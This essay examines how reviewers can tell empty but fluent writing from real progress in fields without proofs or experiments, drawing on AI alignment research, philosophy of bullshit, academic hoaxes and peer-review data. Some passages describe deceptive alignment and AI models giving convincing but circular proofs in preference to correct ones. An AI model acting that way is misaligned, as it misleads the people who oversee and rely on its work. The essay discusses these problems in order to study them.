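# How to Tell Fluent Nonsense from Real Conceptual Progress Where Nothing Can Be Proved or Measured

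## What a reviewer has to judge when no proof or experiment settles the matter

Reviewers can usually check a paper's claims for themselves. A chemist can repeat a synthesis, and a mathematician can go through a proof line by line. Philosophy is the oldest field with few such checks, and parts of theoretical physics and of AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to have the aims their developers intend) have the same problem. Reviewers in these fields must rely mostly on the argument itself, and a well-written argument with no substance can look a lot like a good one.

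AI research includes some claims that a computer can check and others that it can't. Mathematicians, and now AI systems, write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Once Lean accepts a proof, nobody needs to ask whether its author understood it or whether the prose around it is persuasive, though someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the theorem people cared about. No program can check whether a certain training method gives a model honest aims rather than a habit of sounding honest, or whether a claim about what makes something an agent is right.

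In this subject, "formal ground truth" means a fixed answer, supplied by proof, calculation or measurement, that anyone can check a claim against. A question is conceptual if it has no accessible correct answer and no agreed method for settling it, but arguments can still make progress on it. The last condition excludes questions that are hopeless.

A claim's content is what it rules out, so a claim has content if someone can describe a situation that would make it false. "This model never helps with forgery" has content because one forged passport would refute it. The situation need not be possible. A definition of agency, for example, may be necessarily true if it is true at all, but it still has content if someone can describe a case that would count against it, such as a system that fits the definition but that nobody would call an agent. Fluency is how easily a text reads, whatever its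 content. Language models write fluently on any subject at very little cost, which is one reason journals and conferences now receive so many submissions, and it means that fluency is almost no evidence of content.

### Which research has a check

*Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, sorts research by the tools people have for evaluating it. In what Carlsmith calls "number go up" domains, researchers try to improve a single number, such as a model's error in predicting internet text. Parts of alignment belong here, because researchers can measure how often a model flatters its users and try to lower the rate. Normal science involves fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and whether the interpretation fits the other data. Researchers can still learn from experiments, though, and formal methods (mathematics and logic)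 catch many mistakes. Carlsmith puts a lot of alignment research in this second category.

Conceptual research deals with questions that neither experiments nor formal methods help much to answer. Carlsmith writes that people evaluate it mainly by "thinking about it" and arguing, and no later result shows who was right. Carlsmith's examples from alignment include theories of agency, proposals that nobody can test yet, and the overall case that a system is safe to use. Carlsmith thinks the human record of evaluating such work looks "pretty weak", granting that philosophy and ethics have made progress but pointing to disagreements far wider and more persistent than those in the empirical sciences.

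Carlsmith counts research as conceptual only if tests cannot help before someone has to evaluate it, so a question can leave the category once tests become available. Speculation about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to serve some other aim, once rested entirely on argument, but experimenters can now test parts of it. The category also does not depend on how much deep thought the work took. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough in the ordinary sense, but it falls outside Carlsmith's category because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions.

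Readers of the essay disputed the division in the comments below it. One pointed out that ordinary science is full of conceptual work. Published figures for how long certain neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed cluster around one millisecond in some sources and ten in others. The commenter guessed that the shorter figure is actually the time the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between nerve cells, a mistake that repeating the experiment would not reveal. Carlsmith replied that it takes conceptual skill to think of this explanation, but that an experiment can probably then test it. The commenter was not satisfied, and the reply applies to any kind of reviewing. When a referee reports that a paper is missing something, others can usually confirm it, but they have no specific claim to check if the referee reports that the paper is complete.

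Another commenter thought the three categories were a distraction and wanted a single scale from easy-to-verify to hard-to-verify progress. Carlsmith agreed that difficulty of verification is what ultimately matters, but insisted on saying where the difficulty comes from. For a reviewer, Carlsmith seems to be right, because "hard to verify" also describes a ten-year drug trial, and the money and time that would complete the trial would do little to resolve a disputed definition of agency.

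### Why the gap matters if AI does the research

A leading plan for making very capable AI safe is to have AI systems do much of the alignment research. This already works to some extent where a benchmark exists. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes research agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that were given one fault at a time to fix, such as deception or giving in to users who try to talk a model out of its safeguards. Public tests were used to judge whether a fix had worked. The experimenters chose these faults partly because such tests existed, and contrasted them with problems that are harder to supervise, such as finding out what a model knows but does not report.

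In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Demski (2025) reports asking models for help with technical problems and getting proofs that looked plausible but, on close reading, assumed what they were supposed to prove. Better models produced flaws that took longer to find. Demski concluded that the models had "a very high preference for convincingness over correctness" when the two conflicted, and called the result "slop". The complaint is now out of date for mathematics, since AI systems can write proofs that the proof checker Lean accepts. Demski had suggested in a footnote asking for a machine-checkable version and counting it as a failure if the model could not supply one, but an argument about honest aims cannot be put in machine-checkable form.

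The danger Demski had in mind comes from John Wentworth, another alignment researcher. A laboratory asks an early, useful AI how to align a far more powerful one. The answer looks fine at first glance, and the laboratory cannot test it without building the dangerous system, so it goes ahead. One commenter objected that an AI producing slop is an AI that does not work very well, so its ideas for improving itself should be no better than its ideas about safety. Demski answered that developers can quickly test the immediate effects of a proposed improvement and discard those that fail, while proposals that seem to work and fail much later get through. That reply meets the objection, although Demski presented the whole argument as conjecture.

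*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives a more careful version. It separates crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, from fuzzy ones, where the criteria are unclear. Many fuzzy tasks are harmless. People can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, for example, without being able to say how. The problem is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If developers train a model on human approval of such work, the errors that survive will tend to be the ones human reviewers miss. AI errors may also look unfamiliar. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. Errors may also be correlated. Ten papers that each find a model trustworthy are weaker evidence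 than they seem if all ten assume the same theory of how models behave.

Science has usually recovered from bad judgement by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light, until the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment cannot count on another try, because the mistake could come to light through the release of a misaligned system. A reader of their summary expected instead that people would know slop exists without knowing where it is, and would therefore discount all AI-written research, with lost productivity as the main harm. Whichever is right, the value of the research is limited by how well someone can tell the good papers from the bad.

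We know less about how far AI systems lag on work of this kind than about how well they do on checkable work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They cite an experiment that all three helped run. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave an agent six days and $3,000 of model usage to answer each. The agents did all the engineering unaided, but the original papers' authors rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of two and one out of six. AI reviewers had warned the agents of many of the faults during the work, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

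Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that an AI had written them, and newer models have come out since. The experiment is also better evidence of a failure to produce good research than of a failure to recognise it. The graders had spent months on the same questions, an advantage that reviewers of conceptual work seldom have, and they reached a verdict easily even though they found the writing dense and unclear. A test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, comes a little closer to measuring judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

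### Four ways a text can fail

When a reviewer has a fluent text on a conceptual question and no ground truth to check it against, four different things may be wrong with the text.

- It means nothing. "Agency is the horizon within which optimisation discloses itself."
- It means something trivial. "An agent's behaviour depends on the agent and on its circumstances."
- It is about another question. Asked whether a training method gives a model honest aims, the author shows that the model scores well on a test of honest answers.
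- It is meaningful but wrong. "Nothing can pursue a goal unless it can state that goal in words." A cat stalking a mouse refutes this.

Only the claim to which the cat is a counterexample is an ordinary error, and its author deserves some credit for ruling something out, which made it possible to find a counterexample. The other defects are harder to catch because they aren't mistakes of this kind. Nobody can refute the sentence about horizons, and the sentence about circumstances is true. The report on the honesty test may be accurate in every line, with careful statistics, and still not help answer the question about aims. A reviewer who checks these only for errors could honestly report finding none, and an editor might take that as a recommendation.

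A reviewer can detect all of these faults without knowing the right answer, which is one reason to think that arguments are easier to rate than conclusions.

### Frankfurt, Cohen and the author's state of mind

Philosophers have written about the first of these defects under the name "bullshit". Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit* defines it by the attitude of the person producing it. A liar and a bullshitter both pretend to be trying to tell the truth, but the liar is hiding an attempt to make others believe something the liar thinks is false, while the bullshitter is hiding an "indifference to how things really are". Bullshit in Frankfurt's sense can therefore be true, if the speaker happens to say something true without caring whether it is.

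The political philosopher G. A. Cohen, in *Deeper into Bullshit* (2002), admired Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* but found that it did not fit the academic writing that bothered him. A student who cares about the truth can believe an empty passage and repeat it in good faith, but the passage is still empty. Cohen therefore looked for the fault in the text, and called it "unclarifiable unclarity". A passage has this fault if it is obscure and every attempt to make it clear produces something that no one would recognise as a version of the original.

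A passage can be obscure even when its wording is plain. Cohen's example is Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could speak, we would not understand him. Each word is plain, but a reader may still doubt that the remark has a point in its context. It can also be unclear why one statement should support the next, and a reviewer of long arguments will probably meet this kind of obscurity most often.

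Cohen passes on a test from a colleague, Arthur J. Brown, that catches some of these cases. The reader adds a "not" to the sentence, or removes one, and checks whether that makes it any more or less plausible. If it doesn't, the reader has not grasped any claim. "Agency is not the horizon within which optimisation discloses itself" sounds as plausible as the original. Cohen says only that failing the test is sufficient for a sentence to be unclear, so a passage that passes may still be empty.

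In his reply, as *Prospect* recounts it, Frankfurt asked what counts as "clear", a word Cohen had expressly declined to define, and how unclear a text must be to qualify. This is a fair complaint about the definition, but it is less of a problem for reviewing, because a referee can quote a paragraph, ask its author for a plain version and read the result without a general theory of clarity. Cohen also concedes that people with different backgrounds will apply different standards, and adds that some of them may be wrong.

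Cohen's account suits a reviewer better because the reviewer has the text but no access to the author's mind. Carlsmith draws a related distinction between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. People who have worked with a human colleague often have good evidence about the process, because they know whether that colleague is trying to get things right. Carlsmith expects such evidence to be harder to get for AI systems. Demski's complaint about convincingness is close to a Frankfurt-style diagnosis of the process, and it may well be correct, but it doesn't help a referee decide which of two AI-written arguments to accept. Cohen's approach also gives the author a way to answer the charge. He observes that defenders of Hegel need only show that what Hegel wrote, read with some ingenuity, makes sense, whether or not Hegel cared about the truth.

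Reviewers have to look for other defects besides unclarity. Demski's circular proofs were clear enough for a reader to find the circularity, and Cohen would call them "rubbish", his word for arguments grossly deficient in logic or in their handling of evidence. Writing that is both clear and true can also mislead. *What's Wrong with Bullshit* (2024), an article in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, faults the best-known accounts of bullshit for neglecting the "truth-tracking" kind, such as a graph whose points are all accurate but whose layout deceives. Asking for a plainer version of that graph would not reveal the problem.

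## How nonsense has got past reviewers

Empty texts have passed review in cultural studies, theoretical physics, computer science and philosophy. In several cases the referees' reports later became public or the editors explained their reasoning, so we can see which checks they made and which they left out.

### Sokal and the editors of *Social Text*

In 1996 *Social Text*, an American journal of cultural studies, published "Transgressing the Boundaries: Toward a Transformative Hermeneutics of Quantum Gravity" by Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University. The article argued that quantum gravity, a speculative theory of space and time at the smallest scales, has progressive political implications. Three weeks later Sokal announced that it was a parody.

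Sokal explained in *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies* that he wanted to see whether a leading journal would publish an article "liberally salted with nonsense" if it sounded good and flattered the editors' opinions. Some of the nonsense took a little science to spot, such as the presentation of the "morphogenetic field", a New Age idea, as a cutting-edge theory of quantum gravity. Other parts took much less. The article quoted Bohr and Heisenberg, strung together Derrida, Lacan and general relativity with talk of "nonlinearity" and "flux", and then claimed that science had abolished objective reality, though none of these steps supported the next.

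No referee saw the article, because *Social Text* did not use peer review. Bruce Robbins, a former co-editor, recalls in *Belittled Magazine* that it got "only four readings", all positive. Another co-editor, Andrew Ross, explained the editors' reasoning in a statement forwarded to a mailing list in *Re: Sokal article* (Windward, 1996). He said they found the piece "a little hokey" and would have rejected it as sophomoric or outdated if a humanist had written it. Because it came from a physicist, they saw it as a sincere attempt to find support in philosophy, which might be worth encouraging. They asked Sokal to cut some of the philosophy and footnotes, but he resisted, and the article remained undecided until they assembled a special issue in which it could appear as a curiosity. *Sokal's Reply to Social Text Editorial* says that saved correspondence contradicts parts of this chronology,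 and that the explanation, if true, might be more damning than the incident itself.

By Ross's account, the editors formed a view of the author without assessing the argument. The sociologist Steven Fuller, one of their contributors, did much the same. In Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater* (1996), a collection of responses to the hoax, he admits that he missed the parody and attributed the article's faults to a physicist's ignorance of the history of physics.

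The editors skipped the obvious check of asking a physicist. Sokal accepts that they could not judge the technical passages, but was more surprised that they overlooked the general illogic, which anyone could have noticed. Teri Reynolds, a doctoral student who worked on both physics and literature, wrote to *Lingua Franca* that the editors should have refused the article even if the physics had been right, because it was written with no effort to be understood.

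The literary scholar Stanley Fish defended the editors by arguing that scholarship depends on trust, which Sokal had abused. In the same collection, the philosophers Paul Boghossian and Thomas Nagel reply that this confuses two kinds of paper. Referees have to trust a report of an experiment because they usually can't verify that the experimenter did what it describes. They don't need that trust to judge an essay that interprets known theories, because its whole argument is on the page. This reply seems right, and it applies to conceptual work in general. Reviewers of such work can't rely on an experiment, but they have all the evidence that the author has.

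### The Bogdanov papers

Several refereed physics journals published papers by Igor and Grichka Bogdanov, French twins who had presented science programmes on television. The five papers appeared in 2001 and 2002 and were mostly about the state of the universe at its beginning. Each twin also obtained a doctorate from the University of Burgundy. They always denied that the work was a hoax.

The fullest record comes from *Classical and Quantum Gravity*. The brothers posted its referees' reports in *If not a hoax, it's still an embarassment*, in reply to Kuperberg (2002). One referee wrote only about presentation: a stray letter "h" after some sentences, "filed" for "field", and missing commas between authors' names in the references. The other rated the paper "Sound, original and of interest" and asked for substantial revisions under seven headings.

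One of those headings concerned the central idea. In the physics of heat, β stands for the inverse of temperature and H for energy, and they often appear as the product βH. In a topological field theory, which ignores distances, H is zero. At infinite temperature β is zero, so βH is zero as well, and the brothers treated these two situations as more or less the same. But when β is zero, βH is zero whatever the value of H, so the step needs an argument of its own. The referee saw that something was missing, called the observation "crucial and interesting", and asked for a more detailed analysis. The referee also asked how the supposed initial phase turned into the universe we see today, or at least wanted the brothers to "worry about this issue".

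The brothers sent a longer version in June 2001. In the second report, the referee copied out the seven points and wrote that the brothers had addressed them, but discussed none of the answers. The referee asked for a simpler fifth section, with a toy example if possible, and did not object to the grammar. The journal accepted the paper on 24 August. The brothers later cited this exchange to show that the referee had read and understood their work. They have a point, since the question about βH is a good one. But nothing in the report suggests that the referee checked the answers, and an author can write several pages in response to a question without being able to answer it.

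In *The Bogdanov Affair*, the mathematical physicist John Baez (2004) posted referees' reports on three papers by the Bogdanov brothers. He observes that two of the reports mainly summarise the paper and correct spelling, typing errors and style. He also published a very different report, in which Eli Hawkins recommended that the *Journal of Physics A* reject "The KMS State of Space-Time at the Planck Scale". The *Chinese Journal of Physics* published a paper with the same title after a referee found that its viewpoint "can be interesting", so two referees probably reached opposite verdicts on much the same text.

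The paper's main result was that the early universe, which it assumed to be in thermal equilibrium, must satisfy the KMS condition. Hawkins pointed out that for a quantum system the KMS condition is the definition of thermal equilibrium, so the result "almost goes without saying". The hard part would have been to identify the quantum system, which the paper did not do. Hawkins also objected to an inference about complex numbers. The author had argued that because a certain function can be extended to complex numbers, the quantity you put into it must be complex. By that reasoning, squares could have sides of negative length, because the formula for their area accepts negative numbers. Hawkins's report is only a few paragraphs long, but it stands out because Hawkins asked what the main claim amounted to, as Baez and the physicist Urs Schreiber later did with other passages.

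The examiners of the theses relied on other people's judgement. Grichka passed in 1999 with the lowest grade. Igor failed, but the committee agreed to another attempt if he published three papers in peer-reviewed journals. *French Physicists' Cosmic Theory Creates a Big Bang of Its Own* (Overbye, 2002) reports why Roman Jackiw, a physicist at MIT, thought the second attempt had succeeded. Jackiw did not understand many things in the thesis, but he thought its ideas "could possibly make sense" and saw in it "some originality and some familiarity with the jargon". He said of the requirement to publish, "One has to have trust in the community." Ignatios Antoniadis, who had approved Grichka's thesis, told *Le Monde* that his favourable opinion rested on "a rapid and indulgent reading" and was completely mistaken. The brothers' supervisor, Daniel Sternheimer, vouched only for the part of Grichka's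 thesis in his own field.

The referees were trusting too. Frank Wilczek, the new editor of *Annals of Physics*, which had published one of the papers, told Overbye that referees "rely on the good will of the authors". So the examiners relied on the journals, whose referees relied on the authors. Such trust is usually safe, but apparently none of these people had confirmed that the central argument worked.

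A false rumour exposed the papers. In October 2002 the physicist Max Niedermaier suggested in an email that the brothers had staged a hoax like Sokal's. *The Bogdanoff Affair* (Baez, 2010) describes how the story spread through the field in a day or so. Niedermaier had not read the papers and apologised to the brothers, but by then other physicists were reading them. David Gross, a leading string theorist, told Overbye that the abstract alone showed that they were "nutty". Hardly anyone had looked at the papers before the rumour. The brothers had never put them on the preprint server where physicists read new abstracts every day, as Jacques Distler noted in *Revenge of the French Intellectuals*.

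The editorial board of *Classical and Quantum Gravity* learned of the problem in April 2002 and agreed in September that the journal should not have published the paper, but it made this public only after readers complained. In its statement, which Kuperberg posted, the board conceded that the paper "does not meet the standards expected". The journal did not withdraw the paper but invited readers to submit comments. Hermann Nicolai, who signed the statement as honorary editor, told *Die Zeit* that he would have sent the paper straight back if it had reached his desk. Wilczek's remedy at *Annals of Physics* was to have the editorial board do most of the reviewing.

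Not every physicist thought the case was clear. Jackiw told Overbye that people should be slow to dismiss work as nonsense, especially when they have not understood it. That is good advice for a reader deciding whether to dismiss a difficult book. But a referee who does not understand a step can say so and hold the paper back until the author explains it, without calling the paper nonsense.

### Generated papers, fabricated data and an invented philosopher

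Sometimes nobody read the text. In 2005 three graduate students at MIT wrote SCIgen, a program that assembles computer-science jargon into grammatical papers with graphs and references. A large conference accepted one of its papers although none of the three assigned reviewers had sent in a review, and the students then revealed the hoax. Other people used the program to pad their publication lists. In 2014 the publishers Springer and IEEE withdrew more than 120 generated papers after the computer scientist Cyril Labbé found them with software that recognised SCIgen's vocabulary.

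The grievance studies papers were a harder test because referees did read them. Helen Pluckrose, James Lindsay and Peter Boghossian (not the Boghossian who wrote with Nagel) wrote 20 hoax articles for journals concerned with gender, race and sexuality. When they stopped in 2018, journals had published four, accepted three more and rejected six, and seven were still under review. The best-known paper, in *Gender, Place and Culture*, drew conclusions about rape culture from reported observations of dogs in parks. Readers mocked it on social media, and a *Wall Street Journal* writer began asking who had written it. Its data were invented, so Fish's defence works better here than for *Social Text*. The referees could have asked whether the data supported the conclusions, but they had no easy way of knowing that the data were fake.

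Journals in philosophy and social theory have also published hoaxes. The philosophers Philippe Huneman and Anouk Barberousse placed a parody in *Badiou Studies* under the name Benedetta Tripodi, and the journal retracted it in 2016. In France, two sociologists sent the journal *Sociétés* a deliberately incoherent article about a small hire car, filled with admiring references to the journal's editor. After two reviewers looked at it, the journal printed it almost unchanged. The authors revealed both hoaxes themselves. In other cases, the authors do not mean to deceive. In 2025, *Physics Letters B* published a paper built on an idea from the language model GPT-5, and critics objected that its test did not address the question it was supposed to settle.

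*Hypnocracy* (2025) fooled people about who wrote it. The book, which argues that modern power works by manipulating people's sense of reality, was presented as the work of Jianwei Xun, a philosopher from Hong Kong. Newspapers and magazines discussed it seriously. In April 2025 Sabina Minardi, a journalist at the Italian weekly *L'Espresso*, revealed that Xun did not exist. Andrea Colamedici, an Italian essayist and publisher credited as the book's translator, had produced it in dialogue with AI models. The people who praised it had not confirmed that Xun existed, but they may still have been right about the ideas, so the case is weak evidence about whether they could recognise nonsense.

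### Why readers credit what they cannot follow

Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2015), in *On the Reception and Detection of Pseudo-Profound Bullshit*, studied the same weakness in ordinary readers. They took ten sentences from websites that combine impressive words at random, such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty", and had about 280 Canadian undergraduates rate how profound each one was, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). The average rating was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound, and about a quarter of the students rated the sentences above 3 on average.

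To test whether the students had simply rated everything generously, a later experiment in the same paper added plain statements, such as "Most people enjoy some sort of music", and familiar motivational quotations. Participants found the plain statements much less profound than the random sentences, so the wording of the random sentences raised their ratings. Participants who did better on tests of analytical thinking tended to rate the random sentences lower, though the correlations were modest. Vladimíra Čavojová and colleagues found broadly similar results in Slovakia and Romania in *Reception and Willingness to Share Pseudo-Profound Bullshit* (2019).

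Craig Dalton objected in a 2016 commentary that a random sentence can prompt a worthwhile thought in its reader. Pennycook's group replied that the sentence is still bullshit, because it was produced without concern for the truth. Dalton is probably right about the thought, but the reader deserves the credit for it. This matters in refereeing because a knowledgeable referee can usually think of something sensible that an obscure passage might mean, and may then score the paper for an idea its author never had.

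These experiments were quite different from peer review, because the participants had no special knowledge, saw single sentences without any argument around them, and had nothing at stake. But the results do show that a feeling of depth is poor evidence of content, since sentences with no intended meaning can produce it.

In *The Guru Effect* (2010), the anthropologist Dan Sperber proposed an explanation of how this feeling can build a reputation. Listeners normally assume that a speaker's words are worth the effort of understanding. When an ordinary person says something obscure, they soon give up and blame the speaker, but when they admire the speaker, they blame themselves and suppose that the thought must be deep to be so difficult. The supposed depth then becomes another reason to admire the speaker, and other admirers seem to confirm it. Sperber accepts that it can be reasonable to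 trust an authority on a point one can't follow, but here the trust grows without anyone having understood the text.

In 2009, the sociologist Robb Willer ran an experiment in which students read Sokal's parody. He told some of them that another student had written it and others that a famous academic had. Those who thought it was by the famous academic rated its quality higher and found it more intelligible.

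Sperber's account explains less about the cases above than one might expect. The editors of *Social Text* valued Sokal's credentials, but they did not think the article was deep. The Bogdanovs were television presenters with no standing in physics, and the referee who liked their paper seems to have reacted to the ideas its vocabulary suggested. Fluent use of a field's jargon can apparently get a text past reviewers without help from the author's reputation.

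### What a successful hoax is evidence of

Sokal's conclusions became more modest within a year. In his 1996 announcement, he took the result to demonstrate that "some fashionable sectors" of the academic left had been "getting intellectually lazy". In *What the Social Text Affair Does and Does Not Prove* (1997), he concedes that "not much can be deduced" from the fact of publication. It shows that the editors of "one rather marginal journal" neglected their duty, but not that cultural studies is nonsense or even that its standards are generally lax. The standards might be lax, but showing that would need other evidence.

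A hoax is evidence that a field is empty only if a field with real content would have been much less likely to fall for it, and there is good reason to doubt that. In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon sent a fake research paper with glaring errors to 304 open-access science journals. According to Freethought Blogs' *stones glass houses etc* (2013), 157 accepted it, including journals from Elsevier, Wolters Kluwer and Sage, and 98 rejected it. Among the journals that reached a decision, 62 per cent accepted the paper, compared with seven acceptances out of thirteen, or 54 per cent, for the grievance studies papers.

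Bohannon's result shows that bad papers get published even in fields that nobody thinks are empty. But those two percentages do not show that gender studies has higher standards than medicine, because the two tests were run differently. Bohannon chose open-access journals, many of which earn money from each paper they accept, while the grievance studies team learned from rejections and rewrote its papers.

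Hoaxers also choose their targets. In an earlier hoax on gender studies, in 2017, the hoaxers sent their paper to a journal, received an automatic message pointing them to another that charges authors for publication, and got it published there. They concluded that the field was "crippled academically". A critic quoted in Crooked Timber's *Prickly questions* answered that the episode reveals very little about gender studies. In the same post, the sociologist Elizabeth Berman draws attention to the publisher's business model, which was to charge $1,350 per article, or some smaller unspecified sum for authors who could not pay. A journal that charges this way has a financial incentive to accept bad papers on any subject.

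Hoaxes that editors reject usually go unreported, because a rejection makes no news and the hoaxer has little reason to publicise it. The grievance studies authors and Bohannon deserve some credit for counting their rejections. Sokal made one attempt and described it from the start as "admittedly uncontrolled".

A better experiment would send out two papers that differ only in the feature under test. William Epstein took a similar approach in a study published in 1990. He sent social-work journals two versions of a fictitious article, one reporting that a treatment had worked and the other that it had not, to find out whether editors favoured the positive result. To test for nonsense, an experimenter could rewrite a sound paper so that its central argument no longer makes sense, keep the vocabulary and style, and see whether referees score the two versions differently. Matching scores would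 suggest that those referees had missed the nonsense. Epstein's study received little attention. The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner compared it with Sokal's in 1997 and argued that people demand less rigour from an attack on a target they already dislike.

Even a single hoax without a control group can show that a particular check was missing, which the people responsible can then fix. *Social Text* published an article about quantum physics without asking a physicist, and one conference accepted a paper on which no reviewer had reported. The Bogdanov reports are more useful still, because they show a competent referee asking for an argument and then not checking whether one was supplied.

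To show that a field is empty, someone has to read what it publishes. Most of the case in Sokal's 1997 essay rests on such reading. The funniest passages in the parody were genuine quotations from well-known scholars, and Sokal also examines work by the sociologist Bruno Latour, including a long article in which Latour misunderstands relativity. This is better evidence than the hoax, since anyone can look up the passages and disagree. But Sokal also says he built the parody around the silliest quotations available, and a search for the silliest passages would turn up something in most fields. Robbins points out that *Social Text* had also published Edward Said and Eve Kosofsky Sedgwick. A fair test would need a sample of papers that the critic had not picked and a way to judge each one.

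## What refereeing and authorship can tell

Most readers don't have time to examine a paper's argument closely, so they rely on other evidence, mainly that a journal accepted it and that its author knows the subject. How much weight acceptance deserves depends on how the journal reviewed the paper.

### How a journal handles a submission

Ergo's *Peer Review Policy* sets out a strict version of the usual procedure in philosophy. Authors remove their names from the file, and the managing editors pass it to an area editor who specializes in the field. Neither the area editor nor the referees know who wrote the paper, and the author never learns who they were. If the area editor thinks the paper has less than an even chance of acceptance, they reject it without consulting anyone, normally within three weeks. About two thirds of submissions are rejected this way. The rest go to outside referees,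 who recommend acceptance, minor revisions or rejection and must give reasons. The journal needs at least two reports to accept a paper but can reject it on a single negative one. Under the policy, the referees' job is to evaluate papers, not to improve them.

At BJPS, a leading journal in the philosophy of science, the chief editors each read every submission and discuss it at a fortnightly meeting before deciding whether it goes further. The Journal of the History of Philosophy asks its referees whether the topic matters, what the paper adds to existing work, whether it leaves out anything important and how well the author knows the sources. It doesn't directly ask them whether the argument works, though a good referee would presumably comment on that.

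A theoretical physics journal such as *Physical Review Letters* works similarly. The editors reject some papers themselves and usually send the rest to two referees, asking them whether the work is correct, new and important. Authors are less anonymous in physics. Referees have traditionally seen their names, and physicists usually post their papers online before submitting them, so a curious referee can quickly identify the author. Papers are also much more likely to be accepted. *Physical Review Letters* is among the most selective journals in physics, yet it has historically accepted roughly a quarter of submissions.

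Leading philosophy journals accept about one paper in fifty. The Journal of Philosophy received 238 submissions between March and May 2024 and accepted four. *Philosophy's Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (2025), on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reported that the same journal received 403 papers in the first half of 2025 and had accepted one of them by July. The site soon added that this number was misleading because it left out papers submitted earlier, and hardly any paper gets through a top journal in six months without revisions. A reader supplied a fairer figure from *Ethics*, which accepted 10 of the 510 papers it received in 2022. The Journal of Philosophy's editors had rejected 192 of the 403 papers themselves, after 17 days on average.

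At these rates, a rejection is very weak evidence against a paper. Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher and journal editor, pointed out in the same discussion that journals ration their readers' attention. If readers can cope with a hundred papers a year, the journal will publish about a hundred whether it receives two hundred or five thousand. Many authors never learn why their paper was rejected. In a 2023–24 survey by PJIP, a project that collects data on philosophy journals, the average journal sent comments on only 45 per cent of submissions.

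### How often referees agree

Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, pooled 48 studies of refereeing that covered 19,443 manuscripts. The average Cohen's kappa was 0.17, which is low. Kappa compares how often two referees agree with how often they would agree by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

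The correction matters because even random ratings sometimes match. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, gives the example in its *Unjournal data update* of two raters who each pick one of six grades at random and still agree one time in six.

A kappa of 0.17 means that two referees agree only a little more often than they would by chance. *Reproducible peer review*, a blog post about a study of two neuroscience journals, describes 179 papers at one of them, each with two reviews, where 61 per cent of the reviews were favourable. Referees voting at random in that proportion would agree on about 94 of the papers, and a kappa of 0.17 would raise that to about 108.

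The true average may be lower still. Bornmann and colleagues found that studies with more manuscripts reported less agreement, probably because a small study was easier to publish if it found high agreement. They found no difference in agreement between the natural and social sciences, or between journals that hid authors' names and those that did not, although only three of the results they compared came from journals known to hide names. Their comparison of disciplines did not include philosophy.

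The organisers of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS measured how such disagreement affects decisions. In 2014 and again in 2021, they gave about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. Whether a borderline paper is accepted depends a good deal on who reviews it.

Low agreement doesn't show that referees are guessing. Measured agreement is lower when the papers are close in quality, as *When zero may not be zero* showed for grant reviewing. Agreement was above 0.6 on a similar scale over the full range of proposals, but often zero among the top ones. Ergo's referees see only the third of submissions that an editor thinks has a fair chance, so even excellent judges might have a low kappa there. Editors may also choose referees with different expertise, perhaps one who knows the literature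 and one who knows the logic, and they will notice different faults.

A referee's verdict also combines several judgements. Two mathematicians can agree that every step of a proof is right and disagree about whether anyone needs the theorem. For similar reasons, *Measuring the Agreement of Mathematical Peer Reviewers* argues that kappa calculated from refereeing data cannot show whether mathematics is an exception among the sciences. Philosophers who split over a paper may likewise agree about its argument and differ about its importance. High agreement would not settle much either, since two raters can share a prejudice or misread a paper in the same way, as The Unjournal notes. When the referees' reports are available, the reasons in them are more informative than the vote count.

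### Good work refused

In the summer of 1964 Peter Higgs, a physicist at Edinburgh, sent *Physics Letters* a short paper on how certain force-carrying particles could acquire mass. The journal had just accepted a companion paper but rejected this one, saying it did not warrant rapid publication. Higgs later heard that theorists at CERN, the European physics laboratory, had not seen the point of it. He added remarks on physical consequences, including a prediction of a new particle, and *Physical Review Letters* published the longer version that October. Experimenters at CERN found the particle in 2012, and Higgs shared a Nobel Prize the following year.

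The journal that rejected Higgs's paper had misjudged its importance, not its mathematics. The rejection also improved the paper, because Higgs then added the prediction that made it famous. But we know the journal was wrong because an experiment eventually confirmed that prediction. If a journal rejects a good paper on what makes something an agent, no experiment will reveal the mistake, so we can't count how often this happens.

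Hindsight can also make referees look worse than they were. The philosopher Neil Levy has tried to explain why journals repeatedly rejected papers that are now classics. Habgood-Coote (2025), in *Neil Levy’s Philosophy, Bullshit, and Peer Review*, summarises Levy's argument as being that later readers know the paper got into a good journal and that an expert audience has not managed to refute it, while the referees had only the text. Habgood-Coote suspects other causes too, including the conservatism of philosophy journals, and notes an awkward consequence. A published paper gains credibility from being in print, and more as people read it and fail to object, so some of its reputation comes from having been published at all.

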